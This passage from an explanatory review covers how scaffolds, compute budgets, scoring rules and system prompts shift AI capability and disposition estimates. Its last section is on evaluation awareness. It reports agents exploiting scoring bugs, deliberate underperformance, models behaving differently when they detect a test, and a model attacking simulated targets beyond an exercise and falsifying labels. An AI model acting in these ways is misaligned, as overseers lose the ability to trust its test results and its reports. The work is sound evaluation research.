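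Wang and colleagues looked for causes by building a simple scaffold with three parts that they could switch off one at a time. One part summarised old history when it grew too long. Another kept a plan visible to the model, and the third listed all the tools directly instead of making the model search for them. The table gives the results on the 24 hospital administration tasks, which required agents to use several websites.

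| Version of the scaffold | Success, Qwen3.6-35B | Success, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 44% | 18% |
| Change without summaries | −39 points | −17 points |
| Change without the plan | 0 points | −18 points |
| Change without the tool list | 0 points | −15 points |

Removing the plan made no difference to Qwen's success rate, but GPT-OSS almost never succeeded without it. The median length of GPT-OSS's runs also fell from 176.5 turns to 63 without the plan, which suggests that the plan kept it working. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were so few tasks, and the effect of removing the tool list from GPT-OSS varied a great deal between repetitions. But the pattern shows why one number may not be enough to describe a scaffold's quality, since two models can depend on different parts of it.

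Scaffolds can also change whether an agent answers at all. Wang and colleagues tested models on clinical calculations and patient histories under five scaffolds. In nine of ten combinations of model and task type, the proportion of tasks answered varied more between scaffolds than the average score on tasks the model had answered under all five. The proportion answered varied by up to 54 points, while the scores usually varied by only 2 to 6. With the ZeroClaw scaffold, Qwen ran out of time in 50 of 96 calculation runs.

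Agents sometimes fail to submit an answer, so a score on all tasks can differ from a score on only the tasks they answered. An evaluator who wants to measure what the model knows might prefer the score on answered tasks, which transfers better between scaffolds. A hospital needs the score on all tasks, because an agent that never submits its answer is of no use to it. The tasks that a model can answer under every scaffold may also be easier than the rest, so a score that transfers well on those tasks won't necessarily transfer well on harder ones.

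### Compute as a dose

An evaluator can also vary how much computation a model uses, by setting its reasoning effort or limiting its time, its turns or the number of tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes). This is similar to varying a drug's dose. A simple response curve would be

log-odds of success = θ + g · log₂(budget) − b

where g is the gain from each doubling of the budget. If g is the same for all models, one ability per model is enough to predict results at any budget within the tested range. If g differs, the curves can cross. Here are two invented models on a task of difficulty 0.

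| Budget | Model X (θ = 0, g = 0.3) | Model Y (θ = −1, g = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 27% |
| 4 | 65% | 55% |
| 16 | 77% | 80% |
| 64 | 86% | 93% |

If model X performs better at small budgets and model Y at large ones, neither is more capable in general. To find out whether real models' performance curves cross in this way, evaluators would have to test several models at the same series of budgets under one scaffold. Results at small budgets might also be a poor guide to performance at the largest, just as low doses of the blood-pressure drug did not reveal its maximum effect.

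GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that the effect of reasoning effort can depend on the scaffold. Under the Standard harness, raising the effort from low to maximum increased the score from 17.5% to 62.7%. Under the Provider Adapter, scores were near 100% at every effort setting, including 98.6% at maximum effort. If the scores behave like success rates, raising the effort under the Standard harness increased the log-odds of success by 2.1, while switching to the adapter at maximum effort increased them by 3.7.

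These scores also allow a rough check of whether the scaffold's effect is additive. When OpenAI made similar changes to the scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, a gain of 1.4 in log-odds. The same gain would have brought Astra to about 87% instead of 98.6%, so the newer model seems to have benefited more. But the comparison only suggests an interaction, because OpenAI tested Sol on the benchmark's public games, the two scaffolds may not have been identical, and log-odds change quickly near 100%. It does show that the correction for one model is an unsafe way to predict another's headline score.

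Some studies treat reasoning effort as part of the model instead of as a setting that can vary. Hardy and colleagues, for example, count GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two different models. This is convenient for a leaderboard, but some of the variance they attribute to models may come from effort, so the coefficient for ranking models at one fixed effort could be lower.

The number of tokens an agent uses is a poor substitute for a controlled budget. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Yao and colleagues found that the Nanobot scaffold cost 2.97 times as much as OpenClaw but completed fewer tasks in full. Shi and colleagues found that their three strongest models used fewer tokens than the five weaker ones at every level of task difficulty, and only 42% as many on the easiest tasks. Neither result means that extra computation makes agents worse. Weaker models repeated tool calls and checked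 their work unnecessarily, so their high token use was partly a sign that they were struggling. Researchers faced a similar problem with pembrolizumab, where sicker patients cleared the drug faster and so had lower concentrations. In both cases, researchers need to compare assigned drug doses or token budgets to separate their effects from the patient's health or the model's ability.

A budget can also determine whether part of a scaffold matters. At the models' normal limits on how much text they could read at once, the commercial scaffolds in Wang and colleagues' study summarised earlier steps in only 2 to 5% of runs, so summaries could explain very little of the difference between scaffolds. For the experiment with three switchable parts, Wang and colleagues reduced the limit to 65,536 tokens. Without summaries, Qwen ran out of room in 67 of 72 runs on the hospital websites, and its success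 rate fell from 44% to about 5%. An evaluator who tested only with a generous limit would conclude that summaries were unimportant, and would greatly overestimate how well the same agent would do without them under a smaller limit.

### Time horizons and the scoring of runs

Some evaluators report capability as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The research organisation METR is known for this measure. Ge and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liu and others, which found that a task's estimated difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. If each doubling of that time T adds k to the difficulty, then

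log-odds of success = θ − c − k · log₂(T)

where c is the difficulty of a task that takes one hour, if T is in hours. The chance of success is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is

H = 2^((θ − c) / k)

A protocol that adds δ to the log-odds of success on every task multiplies the horizon by 2^(δ / k). The scaffold change that raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.9% to 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro added about 0.4 to the log-odds. If k is 0.8, a shift of that size on every task would lengthen the horizon by about 40%.

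The scoring rule can have an even larger effect if agents cheat. In an invented example, an agent attempts 20 tasks that each take a person two hours. It solves eight properly, fails six and passes the other six by exploiting a bug in the scoring software. The evaluator can treat the six cheated runs in three ways. The horizons below all assume that k is 0.8.

| Treatment of cheated runs | Success rate | Time horizon |
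|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 70% | 4.2 hours |
| Leave out | 57% | 2.6 hours |
| Count as failures | 40% | 1.4 hours |

The agent's behaviour is identical in all three rows. Counting the cheated runs as failures shows how often the agent completes tasks without cheating, which an employer would want to know. But it may underestimate what the agent can do, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. Leaving the runs out assumes that the agent would have done as well on these tasks as on the others. If it cheats mainly when it cannot find a proper solution, the estimated horizon will be too long.

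In Yao and colleagues' tests, an agent scores zero if it tampers with protected files, discloses sensitive data or takes a prohibited action, even if it completes the rest of the task. This rule is sensible for choosing an agent to use at work, but the score combines capability with caution.

Scoring can also mark good work as wrong. When Shi and colleagues reviewed the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, they rejected about a third as broken. One SWE-bench Pro task required exact labels and message formats that its instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution would fail. On four tasks from another benchmark, GAIA2, the software never triggered the events that the scoring program was waiting for, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. A scaffold that happens to produce the expected format more often will make the model appear more capable. Rescoring the saved work can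 remove that advantage, but it cannot show what an agent would have done if its run had not timed out.

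## Disposition estimates of AI systems under different instruments and instructions

Yao and colleagues gave an agent a score of zero for taking a prohibited action, so their scores mix what an agent can do with how cautious it is. Estimating caution separately requires a model of dispositions, and the rising curve used for ability is unsuitable.

Suppose a test of attitudes to risk has 100 easy questions, and the best option is a gamble in half of them and the safe choice in the other half. A reckless system that always gambles gets 50 right, and so does a timid one that never gambles. A system with no bias gets all 100 right. A model that assumes the chance of a right answer always rises with ability would give the reckless and timid systems the same low "ability", although they behave in opposite ways. It would also predict the same score for both on a new test where every best option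 is a gamble, when the reckless system would actually get every question right and the timid one would get none.

### A curve with two limits

The two-sided curve of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues avoids this by giving each item an interval, from b_lower to b_upper, within which a system will probably succeed. With the adjustments to its height and slope written out, the formula is

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − b_lower)) · σ(a′(b_upper − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

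where r = (b_upper − b_lower) / 2 is half the width of the interval, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1. Dividing by σ(a′r)² raises the peak to 1. The adjusted slope a′ is steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps the chance of success at each limit between 0.50 and 0.57 when a = 1.

In one item, a researcher can apply for a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble is worth $387 on average, so the guaranteed $500 is best. The risk-aversion scale runs from −3, an absolute preference for risk, to +3, an absolute preference for certainty. The item's interval is −1 to 3, because a mildly risk-seeking system would still take the $500 but a strongly risk-seeking one would gamble for the extra $15. With a = 1, r is 2, a′ is 1.65 and the divisor is 0.93.

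| θ | Lower factor | Upper factor | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The last row is implausible. A strongly risk-averse system would take the guaranteed $500 every time, so this item should have no upper limit. The scale stops at +3, which stands for "3 or above", and an analyst who enters 3 as a real limit will predict failures that should not happen. The annotation rule also makes intervals a little too narrow, because it records the last level at which a system would still choose correctly more than half the time, while the chance of success on the curve at that level is close to one half.

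### Twelve models under graded instructions

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote 1,412 multiple-choice questions about four propensities: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one knows nothing about. They kept the questions easy so that wrong answers would mostly reflect bias. GPT-4.1 used a written scale for each propensity to assign an interval to every question.

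Twelve models answered the questions. Ten were open-weight models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, so the results do not cover today's leading systems. Each model answered with no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) and then with seven different ones. The seven prompts ranged from level −3, an absolute preference in one direction, through a neutral instruction, to level +3, an absolute preference in the other. The researchers estimated a separate θ for each condition.

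A model's *steerability* is the correlation between the instructed level and the estimated θ. It was at least 0.90 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. All twelve models reached 0.90 for red and blue, eleven for risk aversion and ten for ultracrepidarianism, but only four for extraversion.

Estimates can correlate highly with the instructed levels without matching them. Ministral 3 had a correlation of 0.99 for ultracrepidarianism, yet its estimates ran only from −1.61 to 1.07 as the instructions went from −3 to +3. The instructions and the questions also share one scale. Under the prompt for strong risk aversion, for example, the model must choose the safe option unless the risky one has a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value. A model that applies this rule will give the expected answers, so steerability partly measures how well a model follows instructions.

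The lowest correlations for extraversion were 0.12 for Nvidia's Nemotron, 0.30 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 0.60 for GPT-4o. The paper describes Nemotron and GPT-4o as resisting the instructions, but the separate estimates suggest that Nemotron's low correlation, like Qwen's, comes largely from one condition, the strongest instruction to be introverted. Under that instruction, Nemotron's estimate was 2.74, more extraverted than the 1.76 it reached under the strongest instruction to be extraverted, and Qwen's was 3.16. Without that condition, the correlations for Nemotron and Qwen would both be about 0.90.

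The estimates may be on the wrong side of the scale. A system that fails nearly every item could lie far below the intervals or far above them, and it may not be possible to tell which from a record of right and wrong answers. The options the model chose would show whether it had leaned towards company or solitude, but the estimation does not use them. o1 had a related problem under the strongest instruction to be prudent about giving opinions. Its estimate was −13.68, with a standard error of 393.

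A fairer test of stability compares the neutral system prompt with no system prompt, since neither condition instructs the model to show a bias. On risk aversion, Llama 3.2 had an estimate of 1.33 with the neutral prompt and −2.79 without one. The second estimate is lower than those under all seven instructions, including the one to prefer risk absolutely. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the two conditions is only 0.09, or 0.80 if Llama 3.2 is excluded. Much of that 0.80 correlation comes from GPT-4o and o1, which both had estimates of −1.34 in both conditions, although in each case the curve fitted their answers slightly worse than a constant success rate would.

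Changing only the system prompt moved Llama 3.3's estimated risk aversion from −2.13 to 2.22, so an estimate of θ from this experiment describes a model together with its instructions. The method detected such changes but did not predict them, because each instruction got its own estimate. An analyst could test prediction by treating the instructed level as an input, fitting six of the seven levels and forecasting the seventh.

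### Predicting success on unseen benchmarks

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help predict which tasks a model will solve. For each model, they trained two random forests, which make predictions by combining many decision trees. The first used 18 ratings of the capabilities each task demands, such as logical reasoning, and the second also used the task's propensity intervals. They compared the two using AUROC, which measures how well predictions separate successes from failures and which Ge and colleagues also used.

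One comparison used 360 questions about short texts, but the texts contained the answers to only half of them. A model that is too ready to give opinions (ultracrepidarianism) will answer the other half anyway. Adding the interval for ultracrepidarianism raised the AUROC by a little under 0.02 on average, and the gain was similar whether the instructions made the models diffident, neutral or overconfident.

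The other comparison used twelve models and six existing benchmarks that were not designed around a propensity, including the American LSAT and SAT examinations. When the training and test tasks came from the same six benchmarks, the propensity intervals raised the AUROC by 0.0015, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.38). When the researchers trained on five benchmarks and tested on the sixth, the AUROC rose by 0.019 (p = 0.0068), and it rose for ten of the twelve models. A gain of 0.019 means that, out of every hundred pairs of a success and a failure, about two more are ordered correctly. Replacing each interval with its midpoint lowered the AUROC on the unseen benchmarks by about 0.008. A midpoint loses information because an item that requires exact neutrality and an item that a propensity does not affect both have a midpoint of 0.

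The significance test treats the twelve models as independent, although they come from four families and answered the same questions. The test gives good evidence that the gain holds for similar models on these six benchmarks, but weaker evidence that it holds on other benchmarks.

The gain also comes from the tasks' intervals, not from any model's estimated θ, so the experiment does not show whether a risk-aversion estimate from invented questions can predict how a model will behave on the LSAT. The experiment tests transfer to new items. Testing transfer to new instructions would require making an estimate under one system prompt and using it unchanged under another.

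### A battery of 28 propensities

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities. These come from research on people and are sorted into five groups: survival, needs, personality, influence and values. They include preference for immediate rewards, need for power, the "Big Five" personality traits, altruism and respect for tradition. The battery contains 8,376 items, with 48 to 420 for each propensity.

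In one example from the cooperativeness scale, two partners share a batch of files and should ideally process 50 each. A system can process its 50 or take 90 to spare its partner, at the risk of a crash. An overcooperative system fails by taking 90, while an uncooperative one has no reason to, so the interval has an upper limit of 0 and no lower limit.

Each item in the battery is one-sided in this way, but the full set is two-sided because some items detect too much of a disposition and others too little. This should help with the problem that may have affected Nemotron. A system with an extreme disposition will fail one half of the items and pass the other, which makes the direction of the disposition clear, provided the analyst does not treat −3 and +3 as real limits.

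GPT-4o wrote the items, each with an intended interval. GPT-5.1 then judged the interval from the finished item without seeing the intended one. The two intervals matched exactly on 30.5% of items and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%. Exact agreement was 59.7% for items with an intended interval from −2 to 3, which were meant to catch only a strong negative bias, but 7.7% for those with an interval from 0 to 3. GPT-5.1 tended to extend the intervals that stopped at 0 and shorten the long ones. These differences nearly cancelled out, so the average centre and width hardly changed.

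An error of one level matters on a scale with only seven levels. If an item's upper limit is 1 but the analyst uses 0, a slightly overcooperative system will pass when the model predicts that it will fail. Errors like this at both limits would make biased systems look more neutral than they are. Agreement between two OpenAI models also cannot show that either is right. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals have no ground truth, and they did not estimate any AI system's propensities.

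Reading the intervals from the text, rather than estimating them from responses, ensures that they don't depend on which systems took the test. But it assumes that each item works the same way for every system and prompt. Neither this paper nor the earlier one tests its items for differential item functioning (DIF).

### Stated preferences under five instruments

Some researchers ask models directly what they want, to learn whether AI systems have a welfare that developers should protect. Their conclusions conflict. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models have coherent preferences, and that coherence increases with model size. The same year, Mikaelson and colleagues found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the combinations of model and topic they tested. The studies differed in their models, their questions and the outcomes they asked about, so nobody could tell which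 difference explained the conflicting results.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, varied only the instrument, meaning the format of the questions. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations. Every model answered through all five instruments, five times each:

- a choice between two described outcomes
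- a game in which an option earns points but has a cost that rises in numbered steps
- the same game with the steps described in words
- a question about how much of one outcome the model would exchange for another
- a prediction of the model's own next choice

The five scores have different units, so Hung standardised them separately for each model and instrument. This removes differences in overall level and leaves only each model's ordering of the 15 outcomes. He then used generalizability theory to estimate how much of the variation came from each source.

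| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Ordering of outcomes shared by all models and instruments | 0.1883 |
| Change in the shared ordering from one instrument to another | 0.3124 |
| A model's own departure from the shared ordering | 0.0279 |
| Change in that departure from one instrument to another | 0.1963 |
| Variation between repeated answers | 0.3279 |

The study's main result compares the third and fourth rows. Apart from chance, these rows account for all the differences between the models' orderings, and 0.1963 is 87.6% of their sum. Error in the estimates would make this share greater than zero even if all the instruments measured the same preferences. However, the share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2% in 200 simulated studies with no instrument effect, so noise alone is very unlikely to explain the real result. The real share also stayed above 77% when Hung left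 out any one instrument, any one model, or the four outcomes whose scales did not fit the verbal version of the game.

With five answers on each of n instruments, the generalizability coefficient for a model's departure from the shared ordering is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + (0.1963 + 0.3279/5) / n)

For five instruments, this gives a coefficient of 0.348, as the study reports. To reach 0.80, the error term has to be a quarter of 0.0279, or about 0.0070. The error term is (0.1963 + 0.3279/5)/n, or 0.262/n, so n must be about 37.5, which confirms the study's figure of about 38 instruments for these variances. More repetition would help much less, since even unlimited answers on the same five instruments would raise the coefficient only to 0.42.

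The figure of 38 is very uncertain because it depends on the smallest variance in the table, which Hung estimated from only five models. If the effects follow normal distributions, the published figures imply a rough 95% range from about 15 instruments to several hundred. The projection also treats instruments as random draws from a large collection, but some of these were closely related. Choosing between outcomes and predicting that choice gave almost identical average orderings (r = 0.99), and the two versions of the game gave similar ones (r = 0.86). The orderings from the choice format and the numbered game were unrelated (r = 0.01). Using 38 variations on the same three formats would therefore not produce the projected improvement.

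Hung describes 0.348 as the reliability of the ranking a model gives to the outcomes, but the calculation leaves out the ordering that the models share. That ordering is part of each model's preferences, so it should count when the question is whether a particular model prefers free time to repetitive work. The variance of interest is then 0.1883 + 0.0279, and the error includes the change in the shared ordering between instruments. The coefficient becomes 0.65 with five instruments and would reach 0.80 with about 11. Conclusions about what a model prefers are therefore better supported than conclusions about how its preferences differ from other models', although one instrument is too few for either.

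Reliability also varied greatly between outcomes. The coefficient was 0.89 for human oversight and 0.77 for criticism. It was zero for the freedom to leave a distressing conversation, the deletion of a model's weights, a cut in its computing power and the loss of memory. A coefficient of zero means that the five instruments did not reliably distinguish between the models, not that the models were indifferent. With so few models, the highest of the 15 coefficients is probably an overestimate.

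The analysis needed a score in every cell, so Hung excluded three of the eight models. Hermes 3 gave usable answers to only 37% of the questions, partly because it often ran past the length limit. Claude Opus 4.8 gave usable answers to 63% and refused 18%. On the exchange question, every scorable answer from Claude was exactly zero, which left no ordering to analyse. Llama 3.1 was excluded for missing only 5 of its 375 scores. The remaining models answered nearly everything, so the results may not apply to models that often refuse. Refusing might itself express a disposition, but refusals also depended on the instrument. Models refused the exchange question in 8.6% of cases, and it had the lowest share of usable answers.

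Hung used only one wording of each question, one deployment setting and one day of testing. He planned an instrument to observe behaviour in a simulated environment but did not build it, so all five instruments rely on models' answers in a single exchange.

### Safety scores under four configurations

Safety benchmarks often measure dispositions, such as social bias or *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user whatever the facts. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models from early 2026 on four benchmarks, one each for social bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and excessive refusal of harmless requests. Each model ran on its own and under three scaffolds. The main experiment produced 60,112 scored answers.

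Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, while the third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. Part of the drop occurred because splitting the question removed the multiple-choice options from most of the parts, so those copies answered open-ended questions. In a separate comparison using identical questions, open-ended scores were higher than multiple-choice scores by 4.8 points for bias and 19.6 points for sycophancy. A language model marked the open-ended answers while software extracted the multiple-choice ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

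Averages also hid opposite changes in individual models. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.2 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Ana's and Cleo's results in the oral examination cancelled out in the same way. A developer who used the average to decide whether map-reduce was safe would misjudge its effect on both models.

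Gringras then calculated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 (95% interval 0 to 0.879) for a model's average over all the benchmarks and configurations. Gemini 3 Pro had no valid sycophancy results, so the calculation used only five of the six models. Reasonable changes to the analysis gave very different estimates: 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with all six models and a method that tolerates missing data, and 0.00 with the data before exclusions.

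Five models are too few to estimate the variance between models precisely. Even if each model's average were known exactly, the 95% interval for the variance would run from about 0.4 to 8 times the estimate, assuming a normal distribution. The study obtained its interval by resampling the five models with replacement 10,000 times, but only 126 different combinations are possible, and the large number of draws adds no information about other models. The data are compatible with both a worthless composite safety score and a quite reliable one. Gringras cautiously concludes that a single score cannot justify a decision to release a model.

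The interaction between models and benchmarks accounted for about 59% of the estimated variance. The four benchmarks measure different things, and a model that avoids social bias may still flatter its users. So a low coefficient, even a precise one, would not mean that dispositions fail to transfer between protocols. Testing whether sycophancy transfers would require several sycophancy benchmarks, each run under several scaffolds.

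Claude Opus 4.6 also helped build the testing software, although the map-reduce result held when Gringras left that model out. The study shows that errors in such software can distort results. In a side experiment, a program that looked for a capital letter as the answer sometimes picked up the word "I" at the start of a sentence. Correcting this error reduced the gap between two scaffolds on a test of factual recall from 48 points to 15.

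### Personality questionnaires

In a personality questionnaire, subjects describe themselves, whereas in the propensity items they choose what to do in a situation. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that questions like "what would you do?" are too far removed from situations with real consequences. A language model, like a job applicant, can give the answers that look best.

Some evidence suggests that questionnaire results carry over to other behaviour. Romero and colleagues cite 2023 work by Serapio-García and others, who used prompts to give language models different personalities and found that the traits also appeared in other tasks. They also cite a 2025 study by Fitz and others, in which shaping models' personalities changed their levels of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, along with related behaviour.

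Other work suggests that disposition estimates can be unstable. A 2024 study by Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma suggests that models' artificial personalities may change with the questionnaire and the language, at least for models that do not reason before they answer. Hung describes a 2025 study by Tagliabue and Dung, who compared models' self-reports with their choices in a behavioural task and found that the two can differ.

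These findings are compatible because they concern different protocol changes. An instruction to be extraverted can affect both a model's questionnaire answers and its later conversation if the instruction stays in place for both. This effect does not show that the model has a stable level of extraversion without the instruction, or that its level would be the same in another language.

The graded-instruction experiment offers some evidence on extraversion when models are not instructed to show a bias, though it measured choices in described situations instead of self-descriptions. Llama 3.3's estimate was 0.17 with no system prompt and 0.12 with the neutral one. The same change raised the estimate for a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters from 0.03 to 1.69. An estimate that is stable in one model may therefore be unstable in another. To find out whether a trait belongs to the model,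 researchers would need to give the same models several questionnaires under several neutral prompts and in more than one language. They would need to repeat each combination to separate real changes from chance, and compare the answers with what the models do.

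## Systems that behave differently when tested

A researcher can give a model many questionnaires under many prompts and still never observe it outside a test. If an AI system can tell a test from ordinary use, it might behave one way in every test and another way afterwards, like the job applicants who filled in personality questionnaires. The tests would then not cover ordinary use, however varied they were, and close agreement between them would not show that their results hold there.

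Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. It can shift the model's disposition in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this awareness, notes that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model that recognises a test may also deliberately underperform, which lowers its capability score.

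### Why more test items do not help

In the additive model, μ + s + p + (sp) + e, let s now stand for the subject's level in ordinary use, and suppose that recognising a test changes the result by r. The average over n tests with k items each is then

μ + s + r + (average of p + (sp) over n tests) + (average of e over nk items)

With more tests and items, the two averages shrink towards zero. The term r remains because it is part of every observation.

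Suppose an agent respects restrictions 80% of the time in ordinary use, and recognising a test adds 1 to the log-odds that it does so. It will then respect them 92% of the time in tests it recognises. As with a single prompt, adding more test items narrows the error margin around 92% but doesn't move the estimate closer to 80%.

If r is the same for every system, tests still rank the systems correctly. But if r and s vary independently between systems, each with a variance of 1, two long tests would rank the systems almost identically. The generalizability coefficient would be close to 1, but the correlation between test results and behaviour in ordinary use would be only 0.71.

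Deliberate underperformance affects a capability score in the same way. A system with an ability of 2 that lowers its log-odds by 2 on every item will solve half the items of difficulty 0 instead of 88%, just as a system with an ability of 0 would. Tests for differential item functioning would not detect this, because all the items shift together. Apart from lucky guesses and cheating, a system can't normally solve problems beyond its ability, so a capability score still sets a lower limit, whereas a disposition score sets no limit in either direction.

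### How researchers measure recognition

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read records of the model's own work and classify each as a test or ordinary use. For every type of conventional test, the copies classified at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question. However, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, asking a model does not reveal whether it recognised the test while it was answering.

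Researchers can instead read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In the same study, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. The model therefore mentioned far fewer tests than it could identify when asked. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it and outside researchers often see only part of the reasoning.

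Training can change how often a model recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Test scores from before and after such a run may therefore differ because the model's disposition changed, because it sees the test differently, or both. In a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write that recognition has already influenced alignment test results.

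A third method examines the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on these numbers to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The classifier scored an AUROC above 0.7 on all six open-weight models (guessing scores 0.5). It might be responding to the style of the prompts, although *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reports that the signals remain when researchers rewrite the prompts.

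Researchers can also weaken a model's internal signal that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's results for that model. Weakening the signal modestly increased the model's cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic found that the method reduced what the model wrote about being in a test but had less effect on whether it recognised a test without saying so. The increase in cooperation is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots attempts at misuse. If so, the intervention removes some caution that the model would also show in real use.

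Finally, testers can make their tests more realistic and see whether the results change. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the simulated environment from clues in the task itself. Better simulation can remove clues in the environment, but those in the task may be unavoidable, because many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI systems.

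### Results with and without recognition

Developers publish their test results in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees' past work. The company kept each conversation up to the last step and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce that step. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the counts are independent, the 95% range for that reduction is roughly 30% to 70%.

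Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of attempts and Sol's in 2.8%, so Astra might have looked safer only because it noticed the test more often. OpenAI removed every task on which either model showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. The improvement does not seem to be explained by test recognition stated in the reasoning, but removing these tasks cannot correct for unstated recognition.

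Apollo Research also tested Astra in a simulated research task, where it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

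The UK institute had the opposite problem, because it found bad behaviour that might not occur outside a test. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. The model attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed this, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems. However, the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. A model that believes its environment is simulated can therefore be dangerous in ordinary use too.

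Correcting a model's scores for test recognition requires knowing how recognition changes its behaviour, as well as how often it occurs. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found internal evidence that recognition had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. In the additive model, Anthropic has measured how often r is present but not its size or sign.

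*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how two Anthropic models behave when told they are being tested. It used a programming environment that tempts models to cheat, and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line lowered the log-odds of cheating by 1.9 for Fable 5.2 and 0.2 for Fable 5.1. A correction for this effect estimated on Fable 5.1 would have been almost useless for its successor. The work covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Models may also react differently when told they are in a test than when they work it out themselves.

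Other studies find small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites 2025 work by Sheshadri and others in which only five of 25 models showed a gap above 1% between the two conditions in how often they complied with requests. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and others, who found limited effect on behaviour when a model stated in its reasoning that it was being tested. Safety tests seem more vulnerable to these effects than capability tests.

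By contrast, Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues in which ten models were given rules that required them to set aside a value, such as sympathy. The models followed the rules more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. After allowing for noise, about a quarter of the variation in this gap came from particular pairings of model and value. A single correction for each model would therefore still be wrong for some values, although differences in the rules' wording may account for part of that quarter.

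### When models look worse in the test

OpenAI compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The test, Respecting Warnings, gives an agent a work task in which it runs into a barrier, such as a message denying access, that it should not try to get around. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test, the opposite of developers' usual worry that a model will look safer in tests than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

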